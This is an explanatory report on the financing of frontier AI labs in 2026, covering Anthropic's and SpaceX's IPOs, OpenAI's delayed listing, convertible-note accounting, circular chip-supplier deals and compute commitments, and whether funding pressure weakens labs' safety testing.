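# How frontier AI labs are funded, whether the funding is a bubble, and what it does to safety

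## What frontier AI labs are and who pays for them

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable in existence. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and the AI division of Meta, the owner of Facebook. These companies have committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it on computers, and AI sales do not yet cover that spending. The rest of the money comes from investors, lenders and, where a lab belongs to a larger company, the parent's other businesses.

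### What a lab spends money on

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the model performs well. In the first stage, the model predicts each next word in enormous amounts of text, and computers adjust the numbers slightly after each error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and the lab's software adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Training takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. Labs also train many smaller models as experiments that customers never use. The lab pays for all of this before the finished model brings in any revenue.

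Running the model for customers costs money too. Every answer uses chip time, so costs grow with use, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. The industry calls the chips, data centers and electricity behind both activities "compute". Labs rent much of theirs from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion, based on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron brought to light. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft.

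Labs also pay researchers and engineers, some of whom work on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, build filters against misuse, and study whether a model will do what people intend when nobody is checking. This work uses the same chips, and often the same scarce experts, as work on making models more capable. A lab that holds back a finished model for a month of testing also loses a month of sales, and that lost revenue is part of its investment in safety, just as salaries are.

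Frontier labs build general-purpose systems, meaning models for many unrelated tasks. By contrast, IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for sale in 2018, only examines photographs of the retina for signs of an eye disease that diabetes causes. Its maker could estimate roughly what it might earn from the number of people with diabetes and a likely price per examination. Claude writes software, summarizes contracts and answers medical questions, all with the same model. Its future customers can't be counted because nobody can list its uses in advance, so an investor has to guess how much of the world's office work it will end up doing. That is a large part of why informed people disagree so much about what a frontier lab is worth. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, an observer quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after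 record IPO* (2026) attributed the day's swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits.

### The financial terms

A company can raise money by selling equity or by taking on debt. Investors who buy equity receive shares, which give them a claim on any profits the company eventually makes. If there are none, the company owes them nothing. Debt must be repaid with interest by a set date, whether or not the business does well. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. A lab that disappoints its investors is therefore more likely to survive if it has sold only equity than if it has large debts. A compute commitment, a contract to buy a set amount of compute over several years, works much like debt, because the lab must pay even if it doesn't attract enough customers.

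A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. This means investors paid $65 billion for a little under 7% of the company, and the whole company would be worth $965 billion at the same price per share.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO on November 18, offering 980 million shares at $83 each. About 24 million of these came from existing shareholders, who received the roughly $2 billion from their sale. Including the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, the offering totaled 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion. Trading began the next day. CBS News reported that the shares opened at $111.50, reached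 $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon. The fall cut the valuation by roughly $350 billion within hours but didn't reduce Anthropic's cash, since the traders were buying from and selling to each other. A high share price helps a company only when it next sells shares, or pays staff and suppliers with them.

Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last, such as buildings and chips. Morningstar counted $10.1 billion of it at SpaceX in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.72 billion for AI. Accountants subtract this spending from profit gradually, over the years they expect the asset to be useful, and each year's portion is called depreciation. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it records a cost of $2 billion a year. If it expects them to last three years, it records $3.3 billion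 a year. The company spends the same cash in both cases, but its reported profit differs by $1.3 billion a year depending on its guess about how soon better chips will make these ones obsolete.

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In material for prospective shareholders, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. That is $68 billion annualized, but Anthropic's actual revenue over the previous twelve months was far lower because its earlier quarters were so much smaller. For a company growing this quickly, annualized revenue is a forecast that sales will at least hold steady.

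A bubble is a price above fundamental value, held up by the expectation of selling to someone else or by mistaken optimism. The fundamental value of a share is what its expected future cash payments are worth today. Later payments are worth less because the investor has to wait for them and may never get them. If an investor requires a return of 10% a year, $100 expected in one year is worth $100 ÷ 1.10, or about $91, today. If the $100 is expected in ten years, it is worth $100 ÷ 1.10¹⁰, or about $39. An investor who considers the business riskier and requires 15% would pay only about $25. Most of the profits that investors expect from frontier labs are years away, so modest differences in assumptions produce very different estimates of fundamental value, which nobody can observe directly.

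SpaceX hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion at its IPO, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) judged to depend much more on expected growth than on the existing business. Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the company at $780 billion, less than half that amount, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The same article reports that funds which track a stock index would have to buy the shares within ten trading days, whatever their managers thought of the price. None of this proves a bubble, and Morningstar's estimate may be too low.

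### From donations to the stock market

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with donors including Elon Musk pledging $1 billion. Within a few years its leaders concluded that donations would never pay for the compute they wanted. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft made the first of several investments in it, worth $1 billion. In 2021 a group of executives and researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic (Quartz, 2026), and from 2023 Amazon and Google invested billions in the new company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before an IPO, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rented computers to the labs they invested in. Finance writers call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products,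 and early in 2026 Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described the whole industry's funding as "deeply circular".

By 2026 the labs needed more money than even the cloud companies were willing to provide. In March, private investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In February, Musk's SpaceX had bought xAI, the lab he started after leaving OpenAI. In June, SpaceX raised $75 billion in what was then the largest IPO ever, as Ruwitch reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic's IPO broke that record five months later. OpenAI had been expected to follow within the year, but it now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

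| Lab | Status in early December 2026 | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private company | Private investors; customers |
| Anthropic | On the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 19, 2026 | Private investors, then public shareholders; customers |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, on Nasdaq since June 12, 2026 | SpaceX's share sales, borrowing and other businesses |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a public company | Alphabet's profits, mostly from advertising |
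| Meta's AI division | Part of Meta, a public company | Meta's profits, mostly from advertising |

OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade outsiders that AI itself will be profitable, while Google DeepMind has to persuade Alphabet's management, which can draw on one of the most profitable businesses in the world while it waits. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI also have no share price of their own. Axios noted of xAI that people who buy SpaceX shares are mostly buying a space company with an AI business attached. Anthropic is the only frontier lab whose own shares trade publicly, and they have done so for less than three weeks.

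### Two questions, and why they may be linked

The technology clearly works and sells, but the prices investors pay are justified only if profits are large enough, and come soon enough, to repay them. A useful technology can fail to earn such profits if competition drives down what companies can charge and customers keep most of the benefit.

It is difficult to tell whether the way labs are funded makes them less careful, because good comparisons are hard to find. Every frontier lab has rivals, and a lab funded by donations or a parent company's profits might also rush, for prestige or from fear that a less scrupulous competitor will get there first. To blame the funding, one would have to show that a lab takes risks it would have avoided if the same people had been funded differently.

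The argument that a bubble would affect safety starts with labs committing to spend money they don't yet have. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the IPO filing, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. The IPO has since added about $90 billion. Anthropic is unusually rich for a lab, yet it holds little more than a quarter of what it has promised to pay. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, and both will judge the company largely by whether its models keep up with the competition. If a lab in that position delays a model for safety reasons, it loses some sales and risks looking as if it has fallen behind, which would leave it with less money from its next share sale to buy compute for later models. The higher the price investors have already paid, the more progress it takes to satisfy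 them, so an overpriced lab should feel this pressure more strongly than one whose price rests on profits it already makes.

The filing gives this argument some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But lawyers write such documents with lawsuits in mind, so their tone is weak evidence of how a company will behave.

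OpenAI's decision to delay its IPO is harder to interpret. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was putting off the IPO amid worries about AI safety, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). If safety was the reason, the lab let caution hold up its fundraising, the reverse of what the argument predicts. But OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, and investors wanted less than it had hoped to sell. It cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes reported. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported at the end of October that some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. A company that expects weak demand for its shares has a financial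 reason to postpone an IPO. Altman spoke seven weeks before the reports of weak demand, which slightly supports his explanation, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI's bankers were already telling it.

Plentiful money could also make a lab safer. Safety researchers need salaries and chips, and a company with years of cash in the bank can better afford to hold a model back than one struggling to make its next payroll. Shareholders also have reason to fear a disaster, which would bring lawsuits and new laws. If money does make labs safer, a bubble would harm safety after it burst, when the funding stopped. But a fair valuation doesn't guarantee that a lab will be careful. If frontier labs really are worth trillions, the enormous reward for winning may be their strongest reason to hurry.

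## What company accounts show about funding general-purpose AI and narrow products

Anthropic's pre-IPO filing is the most detailed public record of how a frontier lab earns and spends money. The first version, dated October 26, 2026, covered finances through June, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-data firm Sacra, collects the main figures. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

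| Anthropic, 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research, but before interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's financial instruments. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, as Williams noted in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), then lost $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that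 matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive compute is harder to dismiss, because a lab will need it again whenever demand exceeds its plans.

Growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown more to Anthropic's models, which customers liked less that summer than OpenAI's.

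Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on building its next model in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing costs, but Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion, so the figure must include researchers' pay or other expenses. On these numbers, for each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers, 60 cents on research and 30 cents on everything else, slightly more than a dollar in total.

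Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product. Kahn's figures imply about 85%. In June, before the accounts were public, PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private companies, estimated 44% from data on Anthropic's compute. The same chips can be used to serve customers and to run experiments, so the margin depends heavily on how the company divides their cost between the two. The higher figure may overstate the margin, but a lab that spends four times as much on research as on serving customers is clearly losing money because of research.

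### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue, but its operating loss was $0.7 billion. According to Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), most of the difference came from a $72 billion charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion and lets the lender convert the loan into shares at $100 each, or 100 million shares. If the share price triples to $300, those shares are worth $30 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the lab must then raise the debt on its books from $10 billion to $30 billion and record the $20 billion increase as a loss. The lab pays no cash when it records this loss, and it never will if the lender takes the shares.

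Something similar happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, so the right to buy its shares at an old, lower price became far more valuable. Anthropic recorded that increase as a charge, which added to its reported loss. Another $21.9 billion of such charges, on notes and similar instruments, accounts for nearly all of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. About $7.7 billion of the first-half loss came from neither the notes nor operations.

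According to capefearadvisors, similar revaluations account for most of the gap between OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.9 billion and its net loss of $60.4 billion.

The charge reflects a real effect on other shareholders, whose stakes shrink when noteholders receive shares for much less than the market price. But it doesn't show whether a lab can pay its staor suppliers. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, partly because donation charges and pay in shares reduce profit without using cash. At the end of September, the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

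### OpenAI, xAI and annualized revenue

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported in November. ("Adjusted" means that the company leaves out some costs, usually including pay in shares.) OpenAI spent at least $2.09 for every dollar it took in, while Anthropic spent $1.03. One likely reason is the free version of ChatGPT. Sacra puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion, and OpenAI pays for the chips behind every answer, including answers to people who don't subscribe. Anthropic, by contrast, earns 79% of its revenue from customers who pay by usage.

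Outsiders can see less of xAI's finances because SpaceX reports them alongside its rocket and satellite businesses. Most of SpaceX's capital expenditure in early 2026 went to AI. Depreciation spreads that cost over several years, so xAI's losses can look modest for some time after the money is spent, whereas a lab that rents its chips records the cost as it uses them.

Even revenue is hard to compare between labs. In September 2026, many news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was about $20 billion too high by OpenAI's usual method, because someone had adjusted the figure to count sales through partners in full. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

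The adjustment was neither fraudulent nor unusual. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The lab can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic uses the first method, and sales through cloud companies made up 48% of its first-half revenue, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). Comparing Anthropic's published figure with OpenAI's $50 billion would therefore overstate Anthropic's lead, and the $70 billion figure was arguably fairer for that comparison. But it was a poor guide to OpenAI's growth, because readers mistook a change in accounting method for a jump in sales.

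A second problem is that annualized revenue assumes customers will keep buying at the same pace. The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised to staff and others, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is 43 times Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September, 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and 19 times the $80 billion that Sacra estimates as its annualized revenue for October. Someone who thinks the shares are cheap will quote the last multiple, but most customers haven't promised to keep buying at October's pace. Kahn points out that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of a year's revenue at the third-quarter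 rate.

### How a lab loses money on models that pay for themselves

A hypothetical lab spends $1 billion training a model in its first year. In the second year, the model brings in $2 billion after running costs, but the lab spends $5 billion training a successor and loses $3 billion. In the third year, the successor brings in $10 billion, but the lab spends $25 billion on a third model and loses $15 billion. The first two models each bring in twice what they cost to train, but the company's annual loss grows from $1 billion to $15 billion because each new model costs five times as much as the last.

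Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used much the same arithmetic in 2025 to argue that a lab can have a healthy business even while it reports losses. The losses end once training costs stop growing so fast. If the lab in the example spends $25 billion again in its fourth year, and its third model also earns twice its cost, the lab makes a profit of $25 billion that year.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the last and largest model selling as well as the earlier ones did. If the third model brings in only $12 billion, it loses more than the first two made. Labs don't publish accounts for individual models, so outsiders can't check whether each one makes a profit. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter is the best evidence that a model can, since revenue that quarter covered the costs of both serving customers and developing future models.

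A lab also can't easily stop training new models and collect the profits from existing ones. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers who pay by use can switch to a better model in an afternoon, and the older one then earns very little, however much it cost to train. Some of that 80% comes from customers who moved from an older Claude model and might have kept using it if no lab had released a better one. But with several rivals releasing models, a lab that skipped a generation would probably see its revenue fall within months.

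This adds to the cost of caution, because a model delayed two months for safety testing has two fewer months to sell before it becomes obsolete, and the lab may never recover those sales. Enforcing usage rules also costs money. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is around $2 billion, which is a real incentive to overlook violations, though Anthropic did measure this revenue and disclose it to investors.

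### Companies that sell one thing

Mobileye makes chips and software that help cars detect what is on the road and brake in time. Upstart sells lenders a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. Both are public companies built around AI for a single job, so their annual reports are useful to compare with the accounts of general-purpose labs. The table also includes MiniMax, a Chinese general-purpose lab that went public in January 2026. MiniMax's figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which took them from the company's listing documents.

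| Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research cost as share of revenue | Size of IPO | Time from founding to first profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | About 85% | About 60% | $93.5 billion | 5 years, for one quarter |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | Under 30% | At least 268% | About $620 million | No profit by September 2025 |
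| Mobileye, 2023 | $2.1 billion | 50% | 43% | $861 million (2022) | About 14 years |
| Upstart, 2020 | $233 million | 46% | 17% | $240 million | 8 years |

The companies' figures aren't perfectly comparable. Upstart doesn't report a gross margin, so the table uses the nearest equivalent, the share of its fees left after the cost of finding and serving borrowers. Mobileye's margin would be higher without accounting charges left over from its years under Intel. MiniMax's research figure covers only compute.

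Narrow companies are not reliably cheap to fund or quick to make a profit. Mobileye spent 43% of its revenue on research in 2023, not far below Anthropic's 60%, and took much longer to make a profit. Heartflow, whose software models heart arteries from scans, lost $96 million on revenue of $126 million in 2024, after more than a decade in business. Both companies survived long enough to publish accounts for an IPO, so these examples leave out companies that failed early.

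In six months, Anthropic spent more than four times as much on research as Mobileye earned in a year from all its customers. Whether research spending keeps rising matters more than its size, however. A company that sells driver assistance has a fairly good idea of what a finished product looks like, and carmakers that design its chip into a vehicle keep buying that chip for years, so the company can earn back its research spending slowly. A frontier lab has to earn back a much larger sum in a few months and then spend more.

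Running costs also differ. Mobileye's chip runs on the car owner's electricity, and Upstart's model needs very little computing to score a loan. Anthropic pays for computing every time Claude is used. Long tasks, in which Claude might read thousands of files and test its own changes, raise both the customer's bill and Anthropic's costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on all its compute, down from $2.08 in the second. Ordinary software companies expect such a ratio to improve as they grow.

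A lab can sell the same general-purpose model to almost anyone, which partly protects it when one market shrinks. Upstart depends on lending, and when interest rates rose and lenders pulled back, its revenue fell from $842 million in 2022 to $514 million in 2023. That can happen to a narrow product even when its AI works well. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, lawyers and banks, and the same spending on training serves them all. It has some 40 million small customers and more than 11,900 that each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. But five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a rival with a better general-purpose model could take business in every market at once.

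These differences explain why a narrow company can usually raise a few hundred million dollars at a time, with sales in one market to show investors at each round. A lab needs billions before anyone knows how good its model will be. Its investors accept this because they can lose only what they put in, but could get back a hundred times as much if the lab's models end up doing a large part of the world's office work.

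### Where the money has gone

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 tested how much of this risk the public would take. On November 17, Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it offered 980 million at $83. The shares closed just above $97 on their first day, when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). If Anthropic had sold its own shares at the closing price, it would have received about $15 billion more.

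Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Most of these companies make chips or rent out computers, so they stand to gain if Anthropic has money to spend. The two sales together raised $117.6 billion before fees. Added to what Anthropic held in September, that makes about $250 billion, compared with the $895 billion of compute commitments listed in the amended filing.

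Anthropic's valuation has risen about 24-fold in twenty months, from $61.5 billion in March 2025. Its revenue has also grown quickly, so the rise is not necessarily a bubble. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, 33 times its annualized revenue for that quarter. The IPO price was 22 times annualized revenue for the same quarter a year later. Investors therefore paid less for each dollar of sales in 2026 than in 2025, which is not what one would expect if enthusiasm alone had driven up the price. However, the company's growth had begun to slow by then, and a lower multiple is normal when growth slows.

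Private funding has become highly concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion between February and May 2026. In all of 2024, startups worldwide raised about $314 billion in venture capital, according to the data firm Crunchbase. Some of the labs' money came from large technology companies and funds that would never have backed a small startup, so not all of it was diverted from other young companies. But a venture fund that wants a share of AI's gains now has much less choice about where to invest.

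Investors have also put billions of dollars into labs that had no product to sell. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, almost two years before it released Claude, from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced in July 2025 that it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Three months later it released its first product, Tinker, a service that researchers use to adapt existing models. In March 2026 Advanced Machine Intelligence, a new company that Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion to develop a different kind of AI model.

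Such companies have no revenues or margins to analyze. An investor who gives a lab one chance in fifty of becoming worth $1 trillion might pay up to $20 billion for the whole company, before discounting for the wait. At one chance in five hundred, the limit falls to $2 billion, and no accounts exist to show which estimate is closer. The main assets are a few researchers, who can leave. Several of Thinking Machines' founders had gone to Meta or back to OpenAI by January 2026.

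Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of investors funding general-purpose AI without a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it in 2024 with two colleagues and a plan to release nothing until it had built a safe AI more capable than people. The founders said this would shield their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. By the end of 2025 the company had still released nothing. Because it has no customers to lose to a newer model, it can wait without losing sales. But it also has no revenue, so if it needs more compute than $3 billion will buy, it will have to persuade investors to pay for it without a product to show them.

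## What the contracts show: circular deals, compute commitments and debt

Some of the investors most willing to pay for a lab's compute are the companies that sell it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, spent $58.1 billion on shares in AI companies in nine months, according to Osmonbekov (2026). When a lab uses a supplier's investment to buy that supplier's products, outsiders can mistake those sales for demand from ordinary customers.

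### What each company records

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a lab. The lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make and should last five years.

| | Chipmaker | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | None yet |
| Profit or loss | $7 billion profit, before other costs | $2 billion loss each year as the chips age |
| New asset | Shares bought for $10 billion | Chips bought for $10 billion |
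| Change in cash | Down $3 billion | None |

The accounts are accurate, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. In effect, the chipmaker has swapped chips that cost it $3 billion for a stake in the lab. If the lab attracts outside customers, that stake may end up worth more than the chips cost.

If they don't, the shares become worthless and the chipmaker writes off $10 billion. Its $7 billion profit on the chips reduces the net loss to $3 billion, which is what the chips cost to make. If chips are scarce, the chipmaker has also given up the $7 billion it could have made by selling them to someone else. Its own shareholders may lose far more, because if they expected the same sale every year and valued the company at 25 times its profit, they had added $175 billion to its market value.

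Debt changes who bears the loss. Suppose the lab borrows another $20 billion and buys $30 billion of chips, which cost the chipmaker $9 billion to make. The lab then fails, and the lenders seize the chips and sell them for $9 billion, losing $11 billion. The chipmaker loses its $10 billion stake but made a $21 billion profit on the sale, so it is still $11 billion ahead.

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. Even if the companies it invested in had spent all $58.1 billion of its investments on Nvidia products, that would equal only about half of one quarter's sales, so circular deals can't directly explain most of Nvidia's business. This comparison leaves out any money the companies were able to borrow because Nvidia had invested in them. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed", because a slowdown would reduce both its chip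 sales and the value of its shares in customers.

### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

Press reports have put OpenAI's total commitments at around $1.15 trillion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts the deals behind such totals by how binding they are. The table uses that classification and updates the Nvidia deal.

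| Deal | Reported size | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI | $100 billion | Letter of intent, later replaced by a $30 billion share purchase |
| OpenAI rents compute from Oracle | $300 billion over five years | Reported contract with undisclosed terms |
| OpenAI buys chips from AMD | $90 billion | Announced agreement |
| OpenAI rents compute from Amazon | $38 billion | Announced agreement |
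| OpenAI and partners build the Stargate data centers | $500 billion | Announced joint venture |

Adding up the rows would be misleading because Nvidia's money would have gone to OpenAI, while the other sums are mostly spending, and much of the Oracle capacity is part of Stargate.

A letter of intent describes a plan that neither side has to carry out. In September 2025, Nvidia announced one to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). Those systems would use about as much electricity as ten large nuclear reactors produce. In February 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, told reporters that the investment was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later that month, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a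 $30B Bet* (2026) reported that the companies had replaced the plan with the smaller share purchase. Nvidia had also promised OpenAI a backstop, which means it would step in if another source of money failed. By August it had cut the backstop from $250 billion to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026).

In the AMD deal, the supplier gives shares to the customer. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival, granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which the full stake would be worth $96 billion, slightly more than the reported value of the chips. AMD is in effect offering a very large discount, which its existing shareholders pay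 for by owning a smaller part of the company.

Oracle has taken on more risk because it must build data centers before OpenAI pays to use them. The reported contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026 was about $50 billion. Oracle had a backlog of around $523 billion in signed orders it had not yet filled. Matsuoka notes that OpenAI accounts for much of this backlog and that Oracle is borrowing more and more to build the capacity. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would presumably order fewer chips from Nvidia.

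### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. By February 2026 it valued the stake at $60.6 billion using internal models, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Such gains raise Amazon's reported profit without bringing in any cash.

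Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic again that spring and signed it up as a customer for years ahead. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, and Google bought about $10 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic must buy at least $110.0 billion of computing capacity from Amazon and $121.3 billion from Google. Even if Anthropic took all the money on offer, the new investment would cover little more than a fifth of those purchases.

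Grogan is right that a supplier with shares in a lab profits twice from the lab's spending, so it has no reason to ask the lab to economize. Grogan also claims that suppliers inflated the labs' valuations by setting the price themselves, but Anthropic's IPO is evidence against this. Public investors, most of whom sell no compute, valued the company at about four times its February valuation, although they may have taken the earlier prices as a guide.

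Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion for Anthropic's compute commitments proved too low. Other estimates from the October filing ranged from $542 billion, in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), to the $750 billion that Kahn reported, partly because Anthropic had left the totals in its table blank. The November 10 amendment put purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, at $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The table excludes another $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

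The next table shows how easily Anthropic could get out of its largest cloud contracts. The three minimums come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX terms come from Zinner.

| Supplier | Amount | Contract runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
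| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, a little under a third of all Anthropic's commitments. Leases on chips and data centers make up much of the rest, and a tenant normally owes rent for the full term.

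Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much less binding than its $120.5 billion total suggests. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May, when the price was $1.25 billion a month. After later additions, the price should reach about $3.1 billion a month by December. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic could give notice and owe about $9 billion more instead of the rest of the total. But SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice, and its own lab, xAI, could use the same chips.

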